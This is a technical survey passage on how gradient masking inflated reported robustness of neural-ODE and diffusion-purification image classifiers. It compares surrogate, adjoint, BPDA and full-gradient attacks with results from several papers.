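A neural ODE replaces the sequence of updates with a differential equation, $dz/dt = f(z(t), t)$. The image sets the starting state $z(0)$, and the classifier reads the state at a fixed end time. A solver approximates the solution in finitely many steps, so it again determines what the classifier computes. Many solvers adapt their step size. As *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes, such a solver computes two approximations of each step, shortens the step if they disagree too much, and lengthens it if they agree more closely than necessary. The number of iterations $T$ can therefore vary between images.

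The usual gradient for these models comes from the adjoint method, which also appears in attacks on diffusion purifiers. It solves a second differential equation backward from the end time,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z},$$

where $a(t)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $z(t)$. This describes the ideal continuous solution, just as implicit differentiation describes the ideal fixed point. The classifier's output comes from particular steps. If those steps are too coarse, the two can disagree even about the sign. For $dz/dt = -3z$ over half a unit of time, the true solution multiplies the starting state by 0.22, but a single step of the simplest solver multiplies it by $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. A solver with a strict error tolerance would reject that step, and one with a loose tolerance might accept it. An attacker who differentiates through a different solver, or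 through the same one at a different tolerance, faces the same kind of mismatch.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, replaced the first layer of an ordinary network with one they designed to have a provably stable differential equation. Without adversarial training, the network reached 91.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.35% under 20-step PGD at a budget of about 8/255. A comparable network trained with TRADES reached only 76.29% and 45.24%. They traced their network's high accuracy under PGD to adaptive solvers.

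They then tested other attacks and concluded that the robustness came mainly from the solvers. Adaptive step sizes masked the gradient from PGD but didn't protect the network from the gradient-free SPSA attack or from CW. CW also uses gradients, though in a different procedure from PGD, so the gradients can't have been completely uninformative. These results are consistent with the stability theorem, which guarantees that sufficiently small changes to the input have small effects on the continuous solution. The theorem doesn't establish that 8/255 is small enough, and it doesn't cover the error of a coarse solver.

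SODEF, from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), combines neural ODEs with equilibrium models. It puts an ODE layer between a feature extractor and the final classifier, and trains the layer to pull each class toward its own stable equilibrium point. The paper raises the possibility that ODE layers mask gradients. With a TRADES-trained network as the feature extractor, it reports 57.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.69% for that network alone.

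SODEF's evaluation included a transfer attack from its TRADES network without the ODE layer, which should have avoided any gradient masking. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* found that this attack was flawed because AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the network it is attacking. The TRADES network resists more than half of the attacks, so most of the "adversarial" images that reached SODEF were clean. AutoAttack also stops strengthening an image once the network misclassifies it, so the remaining images may have crossed the decision boundary only slightly.

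The reevaluation again used a transfer attack, but with a different optimizer. It ran 100 steps of an adaptive PGD with three different losses on the network without the ODE layer, maximized the loss for every image, and tested all the results on SODEF. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, compared with 60.9% on the images from AutoAttack. The static network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.9% on the same test images. The transfer attack therefore removed the reported improvement without using gradients through any solver. The difference of 17 images between SODEF and the static network is too small to show convincingly that the ODE layer does harm.

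## Attacking diffusion purifiers through fewer denoising steps

A diffusion purifier, like a neural ODE, approximates a continuous process in a finite number of steps. DiffPure takes 100 small steps to denoise a small photograph, which is too many for most attackers to differentiate through with ordinary backpropagation. Lee and Kim's attacks approximated the same process in 4 to 20 larger steps. Most of these attacks were far stronger than the ones purifier designers had relied on, even though the attacked and deployed loops ran for different numbers of steps.

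### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models number their noise levels, here from 0 for a clean image to 1,000 for almost pure noise. A purifier raises the input image $x$ to an intermediate level $t^*$ in a single calculation:

$$z_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\xi .$$

Here $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the level $t$ rises. Choosing $t^*$ is a compromise, because too little noise leaves the attacker's changes intact and too much destroys the image's content. Against changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses level 100 (0.1 in its own notation, which runs from 0 to 1). The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32 if color values run from −1 to 1, the usual scale for these models. On that scale the attacker can change a value by at most 0.063, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

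The purifier then lowers the noise level step by step. At each step, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current state $z_t$, and subtracting the estimate gives a guess at the clean image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

To reach a lower level $r$, the purifier adds a smaller amount of noise back to this guess:

$$z_r = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_r}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_r-\sigma^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \sigma\,\xi' .$$

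Part of that noise is the network's estimate, and part is a fresh random draw $\xi'$. Two common samplers, DDPM and DDIM, differ in the size of $\sigma$. DDPM draws fresh noise at every step except the last. DDIM sets $\sigma$ to zero, so everything after the initial noising is deterministic.

The formula allows $r$ to be any level below $t$. From level 100, a purifier can step to 99, 80, or 0. If it goes directly to 0, it returns its first guess. A guess from a very noisy image is usually blurry, and small steps let the network revise it many times as the noise decreases.

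### An attack on a coarser copy

Lee and Kim's coarse-step surrogate relies on this freedom. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the deployed noise level $t^*$, but choose a schedule with far fewer steps, such as 100, 80, 60, 40, 20, 0.
2. Add noise to the current image, denoise it along the short schedule, classify the result and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier, all the large denoising steps and the noising formula to the pixels.
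4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random draws and average the gradients, as in EOT.
5. Take a PGD step with the average, and return to step 2 until the planned number of PGD steps is complete.
6. Run the finished image through the deployed purifier, with all its steps, and classify the output.

On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim took 200 PGD steps of size 0.007, averaged 20 random runs at each step, and tested 512 images. One experiment with 30 denoising steps in the gradient still took almost ten days on a single A100 data-center GPU.

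Stopping DiffPure after 10 of its 100 steps would not serve the same purpose, since the noise would still have 91% of its original standard deviation. The surrogate runs through to a denoised image. It also has a complete chain of derivatives back to the pixels, so it avoids the zero gradient of backward truncation, although those derivatives differ from the deployed purifier's.

### What larger steps do to the gradient

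A simple model shows what those different links can change. Suppose that every image is a sum of independent patterns, and that the strength of each pattern varies between images with a normal distribution of standard deviation $s$. Suppose also that the network makes the best possible noise estimate for such images. For one pattern, let

$$g = \frac{\bar\alpha_{t^*}\,s^2}{\bar\alpha_{t^*}\,s^2 + 1 - \bar\alpha_{t^*}} ,$$

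which is the share of the pattern's variance at level $t^*$ that comes from the image rather than the noise. Each denoising step then multiplies the pattern by a constant, apart from any fresh noise, and the product of these constants gives the derivative of the purified pattern with respect to the original one. With DDPM, the intermediate factors cancel and the derivative is $g$ for any number of steps. With DDIM, it is $g$ for a single step and approaches $\sqrt g$ as the number of steps grows. The table gives the derivative at level 100.

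| Pattern | DDPM, any number of steps | DDIM, 1 step | DDIM, 5 steps | DDIM, very many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, $s = 0.5$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Faint, $s = 0.05$ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Every derivative is positive, so a coarser schedule never reverses the effect of changing a single pattern, but with DDIM it changes the patterns' relative weights. The faint pattern's derivative is about 18% of the strong one's with very many steps, but only 3% with one step. Each pixel contributes to many patterns, so this reweighting can flip the sign of a pixel's total derivative, much as truncation did in the two-rate loop.

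With DDPM, shortening the schedule changes the output but not the derivative. A long schedule adds new, random detail in place of the faint detail that the noise has covered. In this model, five steps produce about half as much new detail, measured by standard deviation, and a single step produces none. The classifier inside a short surrogate therefore receives smoother images than the deployed classifier does, and its gradient may differ for that reason alone. Real denoising networks are also nonlinear, so their derivatives depend on the intermediate states along the schedule.

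### DiffPure and GDMP under the surrogate

Nie and colleagues had computed DiffPure's gradient with the adjoint method, which is standard for neural ODEs. The paper on GDMP (guided diffusion model for purification) had used BPDA. GDMP adds and removes noise four times, with 36 denoising steps each time. The surrogate kept all four rounds but cut each to six steps. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent.

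| Purifier | Denoising steps, deployed | Gradient | Denoising steps, attacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38 |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84 |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12 |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93 |
| DiffPure, deterministic | 10 | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47 |
| DiffPure, deterministic | 10 | Backpropagation | 10 | 35.96 |
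| DiffPure, deterministic | 10 | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41 |
| GDMP | 144 | BPDA | – | 75.59 |
| GDMP | 144 | Surrogate | 24 | 24.06 |

The strongest surrogate lowered GDMP's accuracy by 51.5 points and DiffPure's by 27.5, from 74.38% to 46.84%. An adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture kept 66.01% under PGD, which is lower than DiffPure's original accuracy but well above its accuracy under the surrogate attack.

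Lee and Kim obtained the 46.84% by backpropagating directly through a surrogate purifier with 20 steps instead of the deployed 100. In the text they call this "direct back-propagation", which a reader could take to mean backpropagation through the deployed purifier. But they label it "surrogate" in their table, and their settings confirm this, since the attack uses steps of 0.005 and the defense steps of 0.001. They had no full gradient for the 100-step version, so the 46.84% doesn't show how much a full-loop attack, which later researchers did run, could add.

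The deterministic version of DiffPure allows a cleaner comparison, because Lee and Kim could backpropagate through all ten of its steps. The attack using the surrogate was only half a point weaker than the one using that full gradient, less than the variation between runs. The attack using the adjoint method, nominally a full gradient of the same ten-step process, was 34.5 points weaker. As with neural ODEs, the adjoint gradient is exact only for the continuous process, and the solver's errors can corrupt it. The surrogate's gradient was far more useful because it was correct, although for a slightly different function from the deployed one.

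BPDA was weaker still, leaving DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy. BPDA is also weak compared with exact gradients, not only with a surrogate, as results on ADP show. ADP is an earlier purifier that takes at most eight steps, so Lee and Kim could differentiate through its whole loop. This reduced its accuracy to 33.48%, from the 66.91% in its original evaluation, which had also relied on BPDA.

GDMP's guidance is an example of a design flaw that a weak attack can hide. At every denoising step, GDMP moves the state toward a noisy copy of the input image so that purification preserves the content. This is a form of input injection, and if the input is adversarial, it also lets the attacker's changes affect each step directly. Lee and Kim compared no guidance with guidance based on two similarity measures, mean squared error (MSE) and SSIM, which compares local structure.

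| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| MSE | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| SSIM | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

The three versions are within 1.6 points of each other under BPDA but differ by more than 31 points under the surrogate, which shows that guidance makes the purifier much easier to fool. A designer who had only the first two columns would reasonably have chosen SSIM.

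The choice of optimizer also mattered. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD, and ADP's was 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD. The comparison isn't equal, because AutoAttack ran for 100 iterations and PGD for 200, but purifier designers had often reported results for AutoAttack alone.

Lee and Kim also tested the claim that a purifier adds robustness to an adversarially trained classifier. When the attack and defense both used five denoising steps, purification at level 100 reduced one such classifier's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and level 200 reduced it to 52.97%. The accuracy of a second classifier, trained with TRADES, fell by 1.3 and 3.8 points at the same levels.

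### Different numbers of steps in attack and defense

To test the mismatch more broadly, Lee and Kim varied the number of denoising steps in the attack and the defense. In one experiment, the attack always used five steps, while the defense used from one step up to the maximum of one step per noise level up to $t^*$. In another, both used the same number of steps, from 1 to 20. In a third, the defense always used the maximum, while the attack used from 1 to 20 steps, the most that fit into 40 GB of graphics memory.

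Robustness rose with the number of denoising steps in the defense, both when the attack stayed at five steps and when it used as many steps as the defense. The first result could reflect poor transfer, as with CNN-F under the first-pass attack. Poor transfer can't explain the second, although a noisier gradient through the longer loop might have weakened the matched attack. DDPM gained more robustness from extra steps than DDIM did.

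The third experiment varies only the number of denoising steps in the attacker's surrogate. At level 100, more steps made the attack slightly stronger. At level 200, they could make it weaker, even though each additional step brought the surrogate closer to the deployed purifier.

The slight gain at level 100 seems to conflict with the earlier DiffPure results, where going from 4 steps to 20 lowered accuracy by 16 points. The two experiments implemented the purifier differently, which may explain this. In the third experiment, Lee and Kim used the denoising formula above, which allows large jumps and adds no fresh noise in the last step. For DiffPure, they increased the step size of a differential-equation solver. The simplest solver for a random process adds fresh noise in every step, including the last, and adds more when the steps are larger.

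With this noise schedule, a last step of 0.025 would leave noise with a standard deviation of about 15 levels out of 255. A last step of 0.005 would leave about 4 levels, and DiffPure's own step of 0.001 about 1. If the four-step surrogate used such a solver, its classifier received visibly noisy images. The deterministic version adds no noise after the start, which would help explain why four steps were enough there, though the defense being approximated also had only ten steps. This explanation is a conjecture, but it suggests an attacker should look at a surrogate's output before trusting its gradient.

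### Repeated purification

A purifier can repeat the cycle of adding and removing noise, as GDMP does. The attacker can again choose a different number of rounds from the defender. In Lee and Kim's experiment, which used noise level 100 and five denoising steps per round, each additional round made the defense more robust but less accurate on clean images.

Against one or two purification rounds, the strongest attack used the same number of rounds. Against three, a two-round attack was stronger than a three-round attack, and against five, a three-round attack was strongest. A five-round attack may have been impractical because its gradient requires 25 denoising steps, more than the 20 that Lee and Kim give as their memory limit elsewhere. But the three-round attack requires only 15 steps, and against three purification rounds it was still weaker than the two-round attack.

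They reported a smaller version of this test on ImageNet, at noise level 200 and a budget of 4/255. Against a one-round purifier, a one-round attack left 19.84% accuracy and a two-round attack left 26.84%. Against a two-round purifier, the one-round attack left 27.85% and the two-round attack left 25.00%. The attack was stronger both times when its number of rounds matched the purifier's. Compared with matching, using one round too many left accuracy 7 points higher, while using one too few left it less than 3 points higher.

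The strongest evidence for short surrogates comes from Lee and Kim's attack on their own purifier. The purifier runs eight rounds at increasing noise levels: four at level 30, two at 50 and two at 125. With one denoising step per level, an image passes through the denoising network 470 times, and the purifier bases its prediction on ten such runs. Lee and Kim tried six surrogates, which the next table lists by the noise level of each round, with the number of denoising steps in parentheses.

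| Rounds in the surrogate | Total denoising steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (5), 50 (5), 125 (5), 125 (5) | 20 | 56.80 |
| 30 (1), 50 (1), 125 (10) | 12 | 56.13 |
| 30 (1), 50 (1), 125 (5) | 7 | 55.82 |
| 125 (5), 125 (5) | 10 | 62.73 |
| 125 (10) | 10 | 60.16 |
| 125 (5) | 5 | 61.60 |

The seven-step surrogate worked as well as any other, although it has only 1.5% of the deployed purifier's steps. Adding single-step rounds at levels 30 and 50 to a surrogate with only the level-125 round made the attack 5.8 points stronger. Doubling the denoising steps at level 125 brought no clear gain, with or without those two rounds. Including each noise level at least once mattered more than following the process closely at any one level. By comparison, BPDA left the purifier with 88.40% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 90.16%.

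### Why a shorter attack can be the stronger one

One possible explanation is randomness. A DDPM purifier draws fresh noise at almost every step, and each additional round adds more. With the number of random runs fixed at 20, the average gradient of a longer surrogate may be noisier, and PGD would then move more pixels in the wrong direction. Lee and Kim suggest that the surrogate may reduce the randomness that accumulates over many denoising steps. If this explanation is right, we would expect the loss of strength at level 200, where the initial noise is also larger.

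The other is that a shorter chain of derivatives behaves better. Each round of purification weakens the effect of the input. In the model with independent patterns, the derivative for the strong pattern falls from 0.69 after one DDPM round to about 0.3 after three and 0.15 after five. A real network's derivatives also vary from run to run, which makes a small average effect harder to detect.

Lee and Kim didn't test either explanation directly. They could have increased the number of random runs along with the number of steps to see whether the longer surrogates caught up, or measured how large the gradients were and how much they varied between runs. In their closest experiment, they attacked one sampler and defended with the other. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

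| Noise level | Deployed sampler | Attack through DDPM | Attack through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | DDPM | 44.77 ± 1.48 | 46.68 ± 1.25 |
| 100 | DDIM | 40.51 ± 1.01 | 37.15 ± 1.31 |
| 200 | DDPM | 50.43 ± 1.11 | 52.15 ± 1.88 |
| 200 | DDIM | 53.63 ± 1.11 | 51.29 ± 1.00 |

The matched sampler was better in every row, but only by 1.7 to 3.4 points, and some of these gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. So a surrogate can use a different denoising rule and still produce images that transfer well.

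The two DDPM rows also provide weak evidence against the randomness explanation. DDIM adds no fresh noise during the denoising steps, so if that noise were the attacker's main problem, attacking through DDIM should have worked better even against a DDPM purifier, but it worked slightly worse. The evidence is weak because the loss from using the wrong sampler may have been larger than any gain from a steadier gradient.

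### A sensitivity test from 2025

If the number of steps in a surrogate is somewhat arbitrary, an evaluator can try several and check whether the result depends on the choice. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this for a purifier called FreqPure and reported that its accuracy "does not significantly change" with the number of denoising steps in the surrogate. The text gives neither the step counts nor the accuracies, and the plot's caption is copied from a different experiment.

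FreqPure uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. At each denoising step, it replaces the amplitudes of the lowest-frequency waves in the current estimate of the clean image with those from the input image. It also keeps the phases (positions) of low-frequency waves within a small range of the input's. Pei and colleagues chose this design after finding that adversarial perturbations do less damage to low frequencies than to high ones.

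On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FreqPure kept 88.28% accuracy under PGD with a surrogate gradient, compared with 94.53% on clean images. Without the two frequency operations, the purifier kept 53.52%. Replacing the amplitudes alone raised this to 87.11%.

Such a large gain needs careful checking because FreqPure copies information from the input into every denoising step, as GDMP's guidance does, and that guidance made GDMP much weaker. Copying only low frequencies may be safer, but Pei and colleagues measured which frequencies are damaged by attacks on ordinary classifiers, where an attacker has no reason to prefer low ones. An attacker who knows about FreqPure could concentrate the perturbation in low frequencies, since a budget of 8/255 allows gradual changes in brightness as well as fine texture.

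The sensitivity test can't settle this, because accuracy would stay flat either if every surrogate had a good gradient and FreqPure were robust, or if every surrogate had the same defect. For example, if the attacker's gradient left out the direct path from the input image into each denoising step, changing the number of steps would not restore it.

Comparison with BPDA gives some reason to suspect a shared defect. On DiffPure, GDMP, and Lee and Kim's own purifier, the best surrogate lowered accuracy by 33 to 52 points more than BPDA did. On FreqPure, BPDA left accuracy at 91.60%, and the surrogate lowered it only 3.3 points further, even though BPDA ignores the purifier's derivatives. A very robust purifier could produce the same pattern, because no attack would lower its accuracy much. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that accurate gradients are still hard to compute for their purifier and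 earlier ones, which makes such defenses difficult to evaluate.

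## What full gradients and intermediate losses revealed about diffusion purifiers

Lee and Kim lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% using the gradient of a surrogate, a purifier with a fifth as many denoising steps as the real one. They noted that nobody had thoroughly compared attacks that use the full gradient. Other researchers have since backpropagated through all 100 steps, recomputing intermediate states during the backward pass to save memory. This lowered accuracy about five points further than the surrogate had on one classifier, but no further on another.

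### The surrogate against the full gradient

*ADBM* makes the most direct comparison. Its attack takes 200 PGD steps and averages 20 random runs at each. Each run has 100 denoising steps, so attacking a single image takes 400,000 evaluations of the denoising network. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network, as the classifier.

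| Gradient | PGD steps | Random runs per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | not stated | not stated | 81.40 |
| Adjoint | not stated | not stated | 71.29 |
| Full, earlier attack | not stated | not stated | 53.52 |
| Surrogate | not stated | not stated | 51.13 |
| Full | 200 | 20 | 45.83 |
| Full | 200 | 40 | 45.64 |
| Full | 400 | 20 | 46.16 |

Accuracy was 5.3 points lower under the full-gradient attack than under the surrogate attack. *ADBM* attributes the surrogate's weakness to its incomplete gradient, but doesn't state how many PGD steps or random runs the surrogate attack used. Its 51.13% appears to be Lee and Kim's result. If so, both attacks probably used 200 steps and 20 runs, and the gradient accounts for most of the difference.

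The "earlier attack" in the table, by Chen and colleagues in 2023, also used the full gradient but was slightly weaker than the surrogate. *ADBM* attributes this weakness to using too few PGD steps or random runs. Its own attack seems to have enough of both, since doubling either changed accuracy by less than the variation between runs.

The surrogate did better on a smaller classifier. Lee and Kim's 46.84% appears to be for WideResNet-28-10. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with the same classifier architecture, using the full gradient, 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs. This left 48.93%, two points more than the surrogate had. They trained their own classifier and chose their test images differently, so the two-point gap means little, but it is no evidence that the surrogate was the weaker attack.

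### How much came from the gradient and how much from effort

Liu and colleagues also ran the full-gradient attack with less effort, which helps separate the two effects. The next table gives accuracy in percent. The DDPM purifier uses DiffPure's procedure with a smaller denoising network.

| Purifier | Originally claimed | 20 PGD steps, 1 run | 20 PGD steps, 10 runs | 200 PGD steps, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
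| DiffPure | 70.64 | 69.04 | 55.96 | 48.93 |
| DDPM purifier | – | 60.25 | 47.27 | 41.02 |
| GDMP | 90.10 | 53.13 | 40.97 | – |

With a single run per step, attacking DiffPure with its exact gradient worked hardly better than the adjoint attack behind the original claim. Averaging over ten runs lowered accuracy by another 13 points, and the longer attack lowered it by 7 more. The original adjoint attack also averaged over random runs, so averaging isn't enough without a good gradient.

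A small calculation shows why averaging over runs matters so much. Suppose the derivative for one color value has a mean only a tenth as large as its standard deviation between runs. A single run then gives the right sign 54% of the time, while averages of 10, 20 and 40 runs give it 62%, 67% and 74% of the time. With PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the color value moves among nine positions. In the long run, its average shift in the harmful direction is about 2/255 with one run per step, 5/255 with ten, 6/255 with twenty and 7/255 with forty. Once the shift has reached its long-run average, more PGD steps don't increase that average, which fits *ADBM*'s result with 400 steps.

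The GDMP results show how misleading a light attack can be, even with an exact gradient. Lee and Kim's surrogate attack, with 200 PGD steps, reduced GDMP's robust accuracy to 24.06%, 17 points lower than the full-gradient attack did with 20 steps. Using the surrogate, they also found that guidance toward the input image was a serious weakness. That weakness almost disappeared under the light full-gradient attack, where GDMP kept 40.82% without guidance, 40.97% with MSE guidance and 38.18% with SSIM guidance. Clean accuracy differs between the two evaluations, so they may have used different configurations of GDMP. With its heavier attack and a larger classifier, *ADBM* measured 22.07%, close to the surrogate's result.

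Liu and colleagues also found an error in the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defenses. It accepts an image as adversarial after a single misclassification, although the defense might classify the same image correctly on another random run. They changed the code to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, about the same as under PGD with 20 steps and ten runs.

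*ADBM* reports an even larger gap between the two optimizers. On a version of DiffPure with five DDIM steps, accuracy was 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD, both with the full gradient. The paper suggests that randomness may disrupt AutoAttack's automatic step sizes. The selection error is probably the larger problem, since correcting it was enough to close the gap in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

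### What randomness does to an exact attack

Even with a perfect average gradient, an attack may be weaker than it could be against any one run. With EOT, the attacker looks for a single image that fools the purifier under many noise draws, and the best change for one draw may be poor for another. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by giving the attacker the exact noise the DDPM purifier would use at test time.

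| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Initial noise | 45.41 |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

In another experiment, they limited the purifier to 128 known sets of noise and gave the attacker the exact average gradient over all of them. The loss still rose much less than when the purifier used one known set. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the attacker averaged over every set the purifier could use. The perturbations came from a single gradient step on 128 images, so a longer search might have found ones that worked better across all the sets.

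Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and are poor at removing adversarial changes. An evaluator shouldn't dismiss this robustness as gradient masking if the attacker can't predict the noise. It protects less well against an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, since they may need only one misclassification.

Randomness also defeats attacks that don't use gradients. *ADBM* ran Square and SPSA against DiffPure, which kept more than 90% accuracy, compared with 42.2% under full-gradient PGD. Square had beaten PGD on an equilibrium model, which showed that PGD's gradient was useless there. The same check would not have revealed a problem with DiffPure's adjoint evaluation, because the adjoint attack was already far stronger than Square or SPSA.

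### Lengthening the purifier under a full gradient

If DiffPure's robustness came from the difficulty of attacking a long loop, extra steps should help less or not at all against a full-gradient attack. *ADBM* varied the number of denoising steps and differentiated through all of them each time.

| Denoising steps | Clean, DDPM | Clean, DDIM | Attacked, DDPM | Attacked, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
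| 1 | 17.58 | 91.80 | – | 41.41 |
| 5 | 68.75 | 92.38 | 31.25 | 42.16 |
| 10 | 84.77 | 92.18 | 41.02 | 41.02 |
| 100 | 90.49 | 93.50 | 45.83 | 41.21 |

With DDIM, a single denoising step was as robust as 100. Liu and colleagues also found that the number of steps made little difference, with accuracy between 41.70% and 43.16% for every length from 5 steps to 100. These results disagree with Lee and Kim's finding that robustness rose with the number of steps even when the attack and defense used the same number. The more recent results suggest that adding steps alone doesn't make a DDIM purifier more robust.

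The DDPM purifier is less robust with fewer steps, but most of that loss reflects its lower clean accuracy. Attacked accuracy is 51% of clean accuracy with 100 steps, 48% with ten and 45% with five.

The clean DDPM column also supports the suspicion that coarse surrogates for DiffPure leave the classifier with noisy images because their random steps are large. With five such steps, the classifier already fails on nearly a third of clean images, so an attacker who optimizes through that loop is partly working on errors that the 100-step purifier doesn't make. DDIM avoids this problem, with 92% clean accuracy in five steps.

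At 100 steps, DDPM is still 4.6 points more robust than DDIM. The gap is more plausibly due to conflict between different noise draws than to a gradient too noisy for the attacker to use, because averaging 40 runs instead of 20 didn't help against DDPM.

### DiffAttack and the loss on intermediate images

Kang, Song and Li (2023) argue in *DiffAttack* that full-gradient attacks may also suffer from vanishing or exploding gradients when the loss is at the classifier, since DiffPure's computation is thousands of layers deep. A loss on intermediate states would have a shorter path back to the pixels. But those states are noisy images, and a classifier trained on clean ones gives poor gradients for them. Training a separate classifier for every noise level would take too much compute.

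DiffAttack's "deviated-reconstruction loss" avoids the classifier altogether. As the purifier adds noise, the attacker's current image passes through noisy versions $x_t$. On the way back, the denoising process produces its own image $x'_t$ at each noise level $t$. The attacker tries to push the two apart:

$$L_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\,\mathbb{E}\,d(x_t, x'_t)\big], \qquad L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{dev}} .$$

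Here $d$ is a distance, $w(t)$ weights the noise levels, $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ balances the two parts. The attacker samples noise levels evenly and purifies the image several times to estimate the averages. At a high noise level, the purifier has taken only a few denoising steps, so the gradient from $x'_t$ passes through just those steps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't repair the gradient of $L_{\text{cls}}$, but they expect a badly reconstructed image to be easier to misclassify.

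They support the idea with a theorem that bounds the distance between the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$. The bound is the sum of three terms, which depend on the denoising network's estimation error, the size of the perturbation and the purifier's normal reconstruction error. If the distance is too large for the last two terms to explain, the estimation error must be large. The theorem doesn't imply that the classifier will make a mistake.

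In the model of independent image patterns from the discussion of surrogates, the new loss can even reward changes that the purifier mostly removes. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the input and the fully purified image. The purifier passes on 69% of a change to a strong pattern but only 2% of a change to a faint one. When each pattern is at its typical strength, a small change to either raises the loss by about the same amount, although almost none of the change to the faint pattern reaches the classifier. Real denoising networks are nonlinear and may fail in ways more useful to an attacker, but the example shows why DiffAttack needs $L_{\text{cls}}$.

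Kang and colleagues report large improvements over earlier attacks. The next table adds results for plain full-gradient PGD with 200 steps and 20 random runs. These come from Liu and colleagues for the smaller classifier and from *ADBM* for the larger one. All figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Purifier and classifier | Earlier attack | DiffAttack | Plain full-gradient PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
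| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64 (adjoint) | 46.88 | 48.93 |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29 (adjoint) | 45.31 | 45.83 |
| DDPM purifier, WideResNet-28-10 | 75.00 (BPDA) | 54.69 | 41.02 |

DiffAttack changes both the gradient and the loss used in earlier attacks, so the drop of more than 20 points on DiffPure doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone. The last column suggests that the better gradient accounts for nearly all of the drop. On DiffPure, plain PGD, which uses no intermediate loss, comes within about two points of DiffAttack. On the DDPM purifier, plain PGD is much stronger than DiffAttack, although the two groups may have used different trained networks.

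The small differences are probably within sampling error. All nine of DiffAttack's reported accuracies on DiffPure, including those on ImageNet, are multiples of 1/64 after rounding, which suggests that Kang and colleagues attacked as few as 64 images. With 64 images, the standard error at 47% accuracy is about 6 points, which is small enough to establish the drop from 70.64% but far too large to show a two-point benefit from the new loss.

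In the loss ablation, which used the same number of noise levels in each case, spreading the loss over the whole process lowered accuracy more than concentrating it in the first or last third. This suggests where to put the loss, but measuring how much the loss helps would require comparing the full attack with the same attack at $\lambda = 0$.

DiffAttack also keeps optimizing an image after it first fools the purifier, because one misclassification may have been luck. AutoAttack's selection error comes from ignoring this possibility. Continuing to optimize could also account for some of DiffAttack's success.

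The plain attacks also cast doubt on the idea that depth alone makes DiffPure's gradient unusable. A small denoising step changes the image only slightly, so its derivative can be close to the identity. In the independent-pattern model with DDPM, the whole purifier has the same derivative with 100 steps as with one. A real network may behave less well, but an attacker should measure the gradient to see whether it vanishes before adding a second loss to compensate.

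### Comparing the claims of newer purifiers

Methods for evaluating new purifiers still vary widely. ADBM is a defense that trains the denoising network to recover the clean image from a noised adversarial one. The ADBM paper tests both ADBM and DiffPure with the same full-gradient attack. With five DDIM steps and WideResNet-70-16, ADBM keeps 47.7% accuracy and DiffPure keeps 42.2%. Two purifiers meant to improve on DiffPure do much worse under this attack. GDMP keeps 22.07%, and a method that optimizes images with a diffusion model's score keeps 13.28%.

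Liu and colleagues propose a similar training method, ADDT, which adds adversarial perturbations to the noise that the network learns to remove. Their main result for DiffPure with ADDT is 62.11% under an attack with 20 PGD steps and ten runs, but this falls to 55.76% with 200 steps and 20 runs. Neither figure is directly comparable with ADBM's 47.7%, because the two papers start from different versions of DiffPure. A fairer comparison is each method's gain over its own baseline under the heavier attack, which is 6.8 points for ADDT and 5.5 for ADBM.

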